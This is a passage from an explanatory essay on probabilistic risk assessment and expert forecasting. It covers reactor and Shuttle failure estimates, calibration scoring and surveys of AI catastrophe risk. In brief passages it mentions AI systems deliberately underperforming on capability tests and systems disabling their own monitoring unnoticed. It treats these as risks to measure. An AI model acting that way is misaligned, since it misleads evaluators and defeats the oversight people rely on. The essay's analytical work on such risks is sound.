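With *p* at 1 in 100 and β at a tenth, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 1,000. That is more than ten times the chance of losing both pumps if they failed independently. A third pump would hardly help, because shared causes would keep the chance of losing every pump at about 1 in 1,000. If all three failed independently, the chance would be one in a million.

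Whatever cuts the power may also disable the pumps. Suppose one power cut in 100 comes from a flood that also disables both pumps, and that the same flood keeps the fire engine away. The table adds these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Chance of a meltdown per year |
|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 1 in 500,000 |
| A tenth of pump failures are shared | 1 in 85,000 |
| One power cut in 100 is a flood that drowns both pumps | 1 in 9,000 |
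| The flood also keeps the fire engine away | 1 in 1,000 |

The chance of a meltdown has risen 500-fold, although each pump still fails about as often as before in ordinary tests. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation gives results that are too low because it cannot account for this link between the initiating event and the protections against it. The 2011 Fukushima accident had such a link. An earthquake cut off grid power, the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

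### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) applied these methods to real plants. Its sponsors knew they were taking a risk. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the officials involved, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They used event trees to define thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They then calculated the casualties for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

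The chance of a meltdown was estimated at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000). For 100 reactors, the central estimate gave a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. Most meltdowns would cause no early deaths. The chance that any of the 100 reactors would have an accident causing 1,000 or more early deaths was one in a million per year, which the summary compared to the chance of a meteor killing as many people in an American city.

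The Commission conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete. But it thought an important omission was unlikely, partly because a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and engineers understood the ways fuel can melt.

### What the Lewis review found

After complaints from Congress, the Commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the factor of five was too small but could not say by how much.

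Their most telling example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. The study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000, so three independent rods would fail together one time in a trillion. If one failure in 100 took the other rods with it, the figure would be one in a million. The study's analysts took these as the lower and upper bounds and used the geometric mean:

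√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two bounds gives about one in two million, 500 times as high. The bounds came from judgement, and the answer depended mainly on the method chosen to average them.

The Commission's staff later produced a better estimate from experience. A test at a reactor in Germany had found the entire shutdown system out of order, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault lasts about two weeks on average before anyone finds it. The chance that the system is out of order when the reactor needs it is therefore

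(1/659) × (2/52) ≈ 0.00006

or about 1 in 17,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown how safeguards can fail together. The builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart, and the fire disabled several systems that were supposed to back one another up. The study gave no sign that fire was an important cause of accidents. But the staff at Browns Ferry saved the reactor by improvising, at one point with a pump not meant for the job, and the study gave operators little credit for this. Overlooking fire makes the estimate too low and undervaluing improvisation makes it too high, and Lewis and colleagues had no way to tell which effect was larger.

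They also criticised the study's attempt to calculate how close the fire had come to causing a meltdown. The last four pressure-relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because they ran out of compressed air, but the analysts treated the timing as random and put the chance of an earlier failure at 63%. Lewis and colleagues observed that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol has about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

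Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute to defend the study's central figure. It concluded that the figure was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. But it agreed that the error range was too narrow, and put the shortfall at a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the Commission's chairman sent Congress a statement that the Commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission still supported wider use of PRA. Its staff could use the method to rank accident sequences and compare designs where the data were good enough, but could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

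Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A routine disturbance had shut it down, a valve had stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators had misread what was happening. The study's ranking of risks was useful even though nobody could rely on its overall estimate, because it had named such disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors. Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were paying too little attention to them.

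### Predicted and observed meltdowns

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or five if the three meltdowns at Fukushima are counted separately. That gives a rate between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, which is four to ten times the 1975 estimate.

Three accidents are too few to settle whether the study's estimate was right. Fukushima counts here as one accident, since its meltdowns had one cause. Over the longer period of 15,000 reactor-years, the study's central figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies 0.75 accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 4%. The top of its range, 1 in 4,000, implies 3.75. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the study did not cover, and if that accident is excluded, the chance of seeing at least two is about 17%.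 American reactors have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The central figure implies 0.25 over that period, and the chance of at least one is about 22%. So 1 in 20,000 was probably too low for the world's reactors, but the American record alone does not refute it.

The method looks worse when accidents are measured by their cost. The 2012 paper finds that risk assessments underestimated the frequency of nuclear accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found such assessments far too optimistic. Part of the hundredfold gap may come from differences in which costs are counted. The 1975 study left out damage to the plant and the cost of replacing its electricity, which together can make up most of the total when little radioactivity escapes.

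The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses PRA in much of its work, in combination with engineering judgement.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers had put it at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

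The low figure looked as if it had been carefully built up from the risks of individual parts. In a later memoir, Feynman described a document that put the chance of an engine pipe bursting at 1 in 10 million, a figure nobody could have run enough tests to establish. He concluded that somebody had chosen the numbers for the parts so that they would add up to 1 in 100,000. An official responsible for launch safety had more simply counted earlier rockets and found that 121 of almost 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100.

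*Challenger* also had a common-cause failure. The joint that leaked had two rubber seals, the second as a backup for the first, and the cold that morning stiffened both.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 with two losses in 135 missions. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%.

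Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used what they had learned to estimate the risk of the early flights, given the hardware used at the time. They put the chance of disaster at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. Those estimates imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights. NASA had one, and the chance of one or none was about 25% if the estimates were right. But a constant risk of 1 in 100 would also produce at least one loss in 25 flights about 22% of the time. The early record is therefore enough to rule out the managers' figure, but not to determine whether the engineers were right or underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

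### Six steps for AI

Murray and colleagues proposed a method for AI in December 2025 that uses the same kind of arithmetic. They have applied it in depth only to cyberattacks, though they believe it would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

Analysts first choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists of attackers, targets and attack types give 560 combinations. Analysts keep a small number that are plausible or supported by past incidents, including some in which AI might help the attacker most.

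Next they break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

They divide the chance of success further, much as in a fault tree. An attacker may have to get into a network *and* run malicious code there, but can get in by tricking an employee *or* by exploiting a flaw in the software.

In the third step they estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past incidents where possible. One scenario is a criminal group attacking a small business with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The most likely values include 50% for getting malicious code to run, 70% for gaining an administrator's powers and 90% for collecting files worth stealing. The chance of succeeding at all three is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 32%. They note beside each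 of these estimates that the source material is weak.

Murray and colleagues falsified three of the scenario's twelve probabilities to test whether an expert reviewer would notice. He objected to all three. When they cut the 90% for collecting files to 25%, he replied that he did not expect this step to slow an attacker much. When they raised the 70% to 90%, he called it only "a little high". They tested one person and had warned him that some values might be false, so the result is better evidence that experts notice large errors than that the original numbers are right.

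The fourth step is to pick indicators of what an AI system can do. Most are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that are inexpensive to run on each new system. The analysts need benchmarks that the best systems have not yet mastered, because a test that every system passes can't distinguish between them.

In the fifth step, experts estimate how AI changes each quantity. The analysts show them a benchmark task and ask what the attacker's chance of success would be if this were the hardest task the available AI could reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. A single risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried having a language model play the experts.

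The last step combines the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and calculates the resulting loss. After many repetitions, the losses form a distribution, which shows, for example, the chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

That distribution covers the experts' uncertainty about average values but not the luck that makes one year much worse than another. Murray and colleagues warn that the distribution probably understates the total risk when losses have a fat tail. For simplicity, they also set the chance of success by any unmodelled route to zero, which leaves out Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

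### Forty-five correlations

In the ransomware example, the range of the overall probability can depend heavily on whether the probabilities of the steps rise and fall together. Murray and colleagues chose baseline ranges of 20% to 90% for running the code, 25% to 90% for gaining administrator privileges and 75% to 95% for collecting the files. Multiplying the low ends gives about 4%, and multiplying the high ends gives 77%. A simulation that draws the three values separately will seldom pick three low or three high ones at once, so it will produce a narrower range. But if one unknown, such as how well small businesses defend themselves, raises or lowers all three together, the extremes are much more likely than they are in the simulation.

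Dependence can also change the average. Suppose there will be either 10 attackers who each succeed 10% of the time or 30 who each succeed 30% of the time, with equal probability. The expected number of successes is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. An analyst who averages the number of attackers and the success rate separately gets 20 attackers with a 20% chance each, or 4 successes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this dependence, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

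Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explain why analysts rarely model correlations between a model's quantities. A model with *n* quantities has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Most current models assume that all the correlations are zero. This is hard to defend for AI, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating 45 correlations from almost no data could add more uncertainty than it removes. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour models with fewer quantities, although these show less about how an attack works.

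All AI risk models rely on tests of what AI systems can do, so one shared cause could affect every model at once. A system may perform below its real ability, either because the testers did not draw it out or because the system held back. Every estimate based on those tests would then be too low, the same effect as the flood in the reactor example. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such underperformance would outweigh any other quantity in their models if they included it.

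Analysts can't list the failures of a general-purpose system in advance, and those failures can also be hard to recognise. Unlike a broken pump, which delivers no water, a failing AI system can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. Since any practical model covers only some possible scenarios, the workshop's participants thought that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can justify a precaution but can't show that a system is safe.

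No one can yet check these models against the catastrophes they describe. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of them instead, for instance by comparing a predicted gain in attackers' success with the results of a controlled trial in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. They also propose building several models on different assumptions. Two models might produce very different estimates of the damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. Using models to compare safeguards is close to the use that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept for PRA in 1979.

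### What a decomposition has to get right

The total is reliable only if the list of paths is close to complete. Lewis and colleagues considered full completeness impossible in principle, so they asked for reasonable assurance that the missing paths add little. Reactor analysts can offer some assurance because every large release requires fuel to melt. Nobody has identified a similar step common to all the harm that a general-purpose AI system might do. A practical way to test completeness is to check whether the tree included accidents that happened after analysts drew it. The reactor tree covered Three Mile Island fairly well but missed the fire at Browns Ferry.

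Each step must also be something somebody can estimate. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert opinion where the experts had long experience, and pointed out that the final odds at a racetrack match the results remarkably well over time. They worried about steps that nobody had experience with, such as the bursting of a reactor's main pressure vessel. Adding steps doesn't solve this problem. If ten probabilities are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. If all ten err in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 1,000. This matters for estimates of AI takeover that multiply several judgements by the same person, because those errors may run in the same direction.

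Finally, the model has to include how the steps depend on one another. Where data on shared causes are missing, an analyst can recalculate the total with the strongest dependence that seems plausible and publish both answers. For the reactor with two pumps, the answers would be 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 1,000.

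## Structured expert judgment where data are missing

When a risk model needs a number that nobody has measured, analysts usually ask experts to estimate it. The US Defense Intelligence Agency began using experts' probabilities in 1976 but stopped a few years later because nobody had validated them (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*). Structured expert judgment is a documented procedure for eliciting, testing and combining such estimates. One widely used form tests the experts on questions with known answers.

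Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed that form of structured expert judgment in the late 1980s. He called it the classical model, and analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

### How the classical model scores experts

The experts answer target questions, which matter to the client and can't be settled with existing data. They also answer 10 to 15 calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to these or soon will, but the experts don't. In an American study of food poisoning, for example, analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

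For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which over many questions should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

Her statistical accuracy depends on how well her results fit that pattern. If *N* is the number of calibration questions, *p*ᵢ the share of true answers that should fall in interval *i*, and *s*ᵢ the share that did, the misfit is

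D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a misfit at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only approximate for so few questions.

An expert could do well on accuracy alone by giving very wide ranges. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ones:

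I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the share of the whole range of plausible answers that interval *i* covers. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over that range scores zero.

Suppose Beth and Carl answer the same ten calibration questions, each with plausible answers from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each person gives the same three values for every question.

| | Beth | Carl |
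|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 25, 50, 75 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each interval | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.25 | 0.0032 |
| Weight | 98.8% | 1.2% |

An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their informativeness score. Carl's ranges are a fifth as wide as Beth's, so he is almost five times as informative. But six of the ten answers fell outside his 90% ranges, when he should have expected one, and her accuracy score is nearly 400 times his. The analyst also ignores anyone whose accuracy falls below a minimum, which is chosen to give the panel's combined answer the best score. A minimum of 0.2% would exclude Carl.

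Accuracy usually determines the weights because accuracy scores vary so much among experts. In 33 studies examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the best expert on a panel typically had an accuracy score 890,000 times the worst expert's. Luck also affects the scores. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the answers. That expert has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert on ten questions and a 24% chance on five.

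To answer a target question, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Averaging their three values is easier but can give absurd results. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, where neither expects the answer to be. On the beef question, where the true answer was 200, the experts' middle values averaged 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to 200, even with equal weights.

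### Do the weights help?

Most experts do poorly when tested on calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies, which ran from 2006 to early 2015, were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues later extended the record to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and about three-quarters of the experts failed at the conventional 5% level. The questions were about the experts' own fields, so professional standing is weak evidence that someone's 90% ranges will contain the true value about 90% of the time.

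Weights tend to look good on the questions used to set them, and the answers to the target questions rarely arrive in time for a better test. Cooke and colleagues therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that performance weights would win at least that often would be less than one in five million.

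Most of the advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the new questions, equal weights had a slightly better average accuracy score, 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights were much more informative. Giving up some accuracy for a narrower range makes sense for an engineer who needs a usable estimate of a corrosion rate, but less so for a catastrophe, where the danger lies in the extreme values that a narrow range may leave out.

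The method also improves single best guesses. The simple average of the experts' medians typically missed the truth by 1.65 times as much as the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and by 1.46 times as much as the median of the equally weighted one. Much of the gain therefore comes from asking experts for ranges rather than from weighting them by performance.

Robert Clemen first questioned in 2008 whether performance weights would work on new questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he tried. If each study were a coin toss, they would do so in at least 9 about 21% of the time.

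Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%, and a coin comes up heads exactly half the time. The two deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one toss that came up tails. The remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, which makes the first expert's record four times as likely as the second's, so he gets four-fifths of the weight. The combined forecast for heads becomes

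0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

That leaves only 32% for tails, the result it will be tested on. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. Every test favours whichever expert was wrong about the question left out.

The bias is real, but Cooke's reply also shows that the weights can be unstable. In one study with 23 calibration questions, removing a single question could move an expert's weight from 77% to 41% or to 100%, depending on the question. Eggstaff and colleagues later tested many ways of splitting the questions and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of 62 studies.

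Cooke and colleagues also tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. In each study, they shuffled the panel's answers 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts are reliably better than their colleagues at judging how much they know.

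Cooke invented the method and helped write most of these tests, so trials by other groups are useful. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) combined his weights with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate, sees and discusses the others' estimates, then makes a second private estimate. The analyst usually averages the second estimates with equal weights.

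IDEA studies often ask each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order. The expert then states how confident she is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. This produces less overconfidence than asking directly for fixed percentiles. Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model's weights to thirteen questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found that the weights can improve on IDEA's usual averages but don't always. They think the stronger reason to ask calibration questions is that the answers provide evidence for whichever method the analyst chooses to combine the experts' judgments.

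Evidence that an expert is well calibrated would help make a risk estimate defensible. Emmett Shear's range of 5% to 50% for p(doom) would mean more if he had given similar ranges for fifteen related quantities and most had contained the true value. But this works only if the calibration questions resemble the target. Researchers can test an expert on contaminated beef with questions about contaminated beef whose answers are known, but they have no such questions about human extinction.

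### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of whether forecasting skill carries over to such events is the 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor examined. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. It also recruited superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters made predictions, argued about them and revised them in four stages over four months.

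Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the winners, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rewarding people for predicting one another has sometimes worked as well as ordinary scoring, for instance in forecasts of how COVID policies would turn out. But they warn that this method depends on more effort bringing forecasters closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict other forecasters is to repeat the last published median, so future tournaments could converge without participants having learned anything.

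AI experts and superforecasters did not converge on the chance of extinction by AI before 2100. The median expert put it at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Those who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement probably reflects different general views of how dangerous the world is.

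In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider the failure to converge puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. They suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already believe when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable would make the same forecasts, so this pattern doesn't establish their explanation.

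The two groups also joined for different reasons. According to readers' comments on the announcement, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Several participants blamed the format, in which people exchanged written comments and often waited more than a week for a reply.

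The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the organisers surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker for the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times weaker could account for the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

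### Scoring the first 38 questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
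|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better here but worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have had the same successes and failures. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, so these results give little reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

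Individually, members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

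The institute then compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so giving more weight to the better forecasters, as Cooke's method does, would hardly change the tournament's estimate of extinction risk. The 38 questions covered only two or three years and many had nothing to do with AI, so skill may still matter when estimating extinction risk. More answers are due in 2030, but for now the scores give little reason to prefer either group's estimate.

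### The expert panel and the AI ensemble of 2026

The institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people today. The median expert estimated a 2% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2050.

That figure depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median fell to 1% in a scenario where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rose to 5% in one where AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The tournament's forecasters misjudged the speed of progress, and an error of that kind about the next few years could change the estimate for 2050 by a factor of five.

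Harford's article described the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems make such forecasts themselves. The same institute runs it. According to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each system searches the web every week, chooses its own sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. At its launch in September 2026, the project used four systems: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

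The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports AI systems' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, again defined as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population. The forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%, three times the experts' figure. The systems disagreed less than the people in the 2022 tournament did, but that is weak evidence that they are right. They have probably learned from much of the same text and can find the same published estimates online, so they may share the same errors.

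AIRO's estimated chance of catastrophe is 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, so more than nine-tenths of the estimated risk falls between 2031 and 2050. The argument for taking AIRO seriously is that AI has become good at forecasting. In July 2026 a system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's standard test. But a good record on questions that resolve soon supports the forecast for 2031 to 2050 no better than it supported the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

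A third group of experts gave far higher figures in 2026. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who answered in rounds and saw how the group replied. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continued. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, which in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy (University of Queensland, 2026). The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. AIRO treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths on its scale.

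Differences in definition may not fully explain the disagreement between the two groups. The institute's panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% by 2050, with a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. In the Delphi study, 18 risks at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, and 10% only if they all occurred together. Unless the risks overlap almost completely, or the Delphi experts were mainly worried about democracy, the two groups disagree about broadly similar events. People will know within a few years which group was closer.

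### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer separate lists of questions. The true probabilities on each list are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she gives 1% to anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

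F is the better forecaster, but it would take an enormous number of questions to establish this. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The calculation uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened:

- G is wrong only about events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of her list.
- On those questions her average score is worse than F's by an amount of the order of ε, so over the whole list the gap is of the order of ε², or 0.0001.
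- Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N).
- That has to be much smaller than ε² before the gap is visible, which makes *N* of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million.

The Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is even less sensitive. The gap is on the order of ε³, and the number of forecasts needed rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

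The arithmetic is correct, but the set-up makes the task much harder than necessary. If F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so most of the luck cancels out and the same calculation requires only about 100,000 questions. If the analyst picks only events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events with a true probability of one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and by the 3/*n* rule that is enough to reject her 1% estimate.

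*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites experiments in which people tend to exaggerate small probabilities. The logarithmic score can encourage this, because a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone torn between 0.01% and 1% does best to report the average, about 0.5%, which is half the top of her range but 50 times the bottom. Forecasters can also underestimate small probabilities, as the superforecasters' 2.3% for the mathematics gold medal suggests.

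An analyst could therefore detect a general habit of exaggeration with a few hundred to a thousand well-chosen questions, and AI systems can easily answer that many. But no score can reveal an exaggeration confined to a single subject. G might be accurate about earthquakes, bank failures and plane crashes and still be wrong about AI by a factor of 10,000.

### An exam on AI catastrophe

Hemming and colleagues collect advice on writing calibration questions. A calibration question should require the same knowledge as the target question and have the same format. It should be neither easy to guess nor impossible to reason about, and should preferably concern the future. Cooke and colleagues suggest starting with the target question and describing an experiment that could answer it in principle but not in practice. The analyst then looks for related measurements that someone has made but not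 published.

For an AI catastrophe, the impossible experiment might be to run a very capable system in 10,000 companies for a year and count how often it switches off its own monitoring without anyone noticing. AI companies can count less serious incidents of this kind in their own systems. An analyst could ask experts how many attempts to switch off monitoring one company recorded last quarter, what share its staff found within a day, and how much the figures will change with the next release. Experts employed by that company would have to skip those questions.

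The questions also need to be ones that people who disagree about the catastrophe answer differently. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the announcement, so the outcomes would reveal little about which group is right. If the worried group gives an event a 12% chance and the unworried group gives it 10%, its occurrence favours the worried group by only 1.2 to 1. If ten such independent events all occurred, they would favour that group by about 6 to 1. A single event to which the groups gave 40% and 5% would favour it by 8 to 1.

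The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Another approach is to ask how an estimate would change if an AI system passed a particular test, as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* does for epidemics.

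An exam with ten or fifteen questions would still be too short to test tiny probabilities. It can reveal an expert like Carl, whose one-in-ten surprises happen more than half the time, but not whether the events he considers one-in-a-thousand happen one time in a hundred. Ruling that out would take about 300 such events, none of which occurred, and they would have to be independent rather than 300 consequences of one faulty system. AIRO already forecasts AI incidents of different sizes, which could supply some of these events.

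Even an expert with a perfect score on the calibration questions would have to extrapolate from the largest incident on record to the death of a tenth of humanity. Some members of the 2026 panel expected earlier disasters to force governments to act before losses got that high, while others thought rapid progress would leave too little time. Calibration questions can test how well an expert predicts the response to a small disaster, but not whether the same response would stop a system much more capable than any involved in the disasters so far.

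## Risks that come from adversaries who adapt

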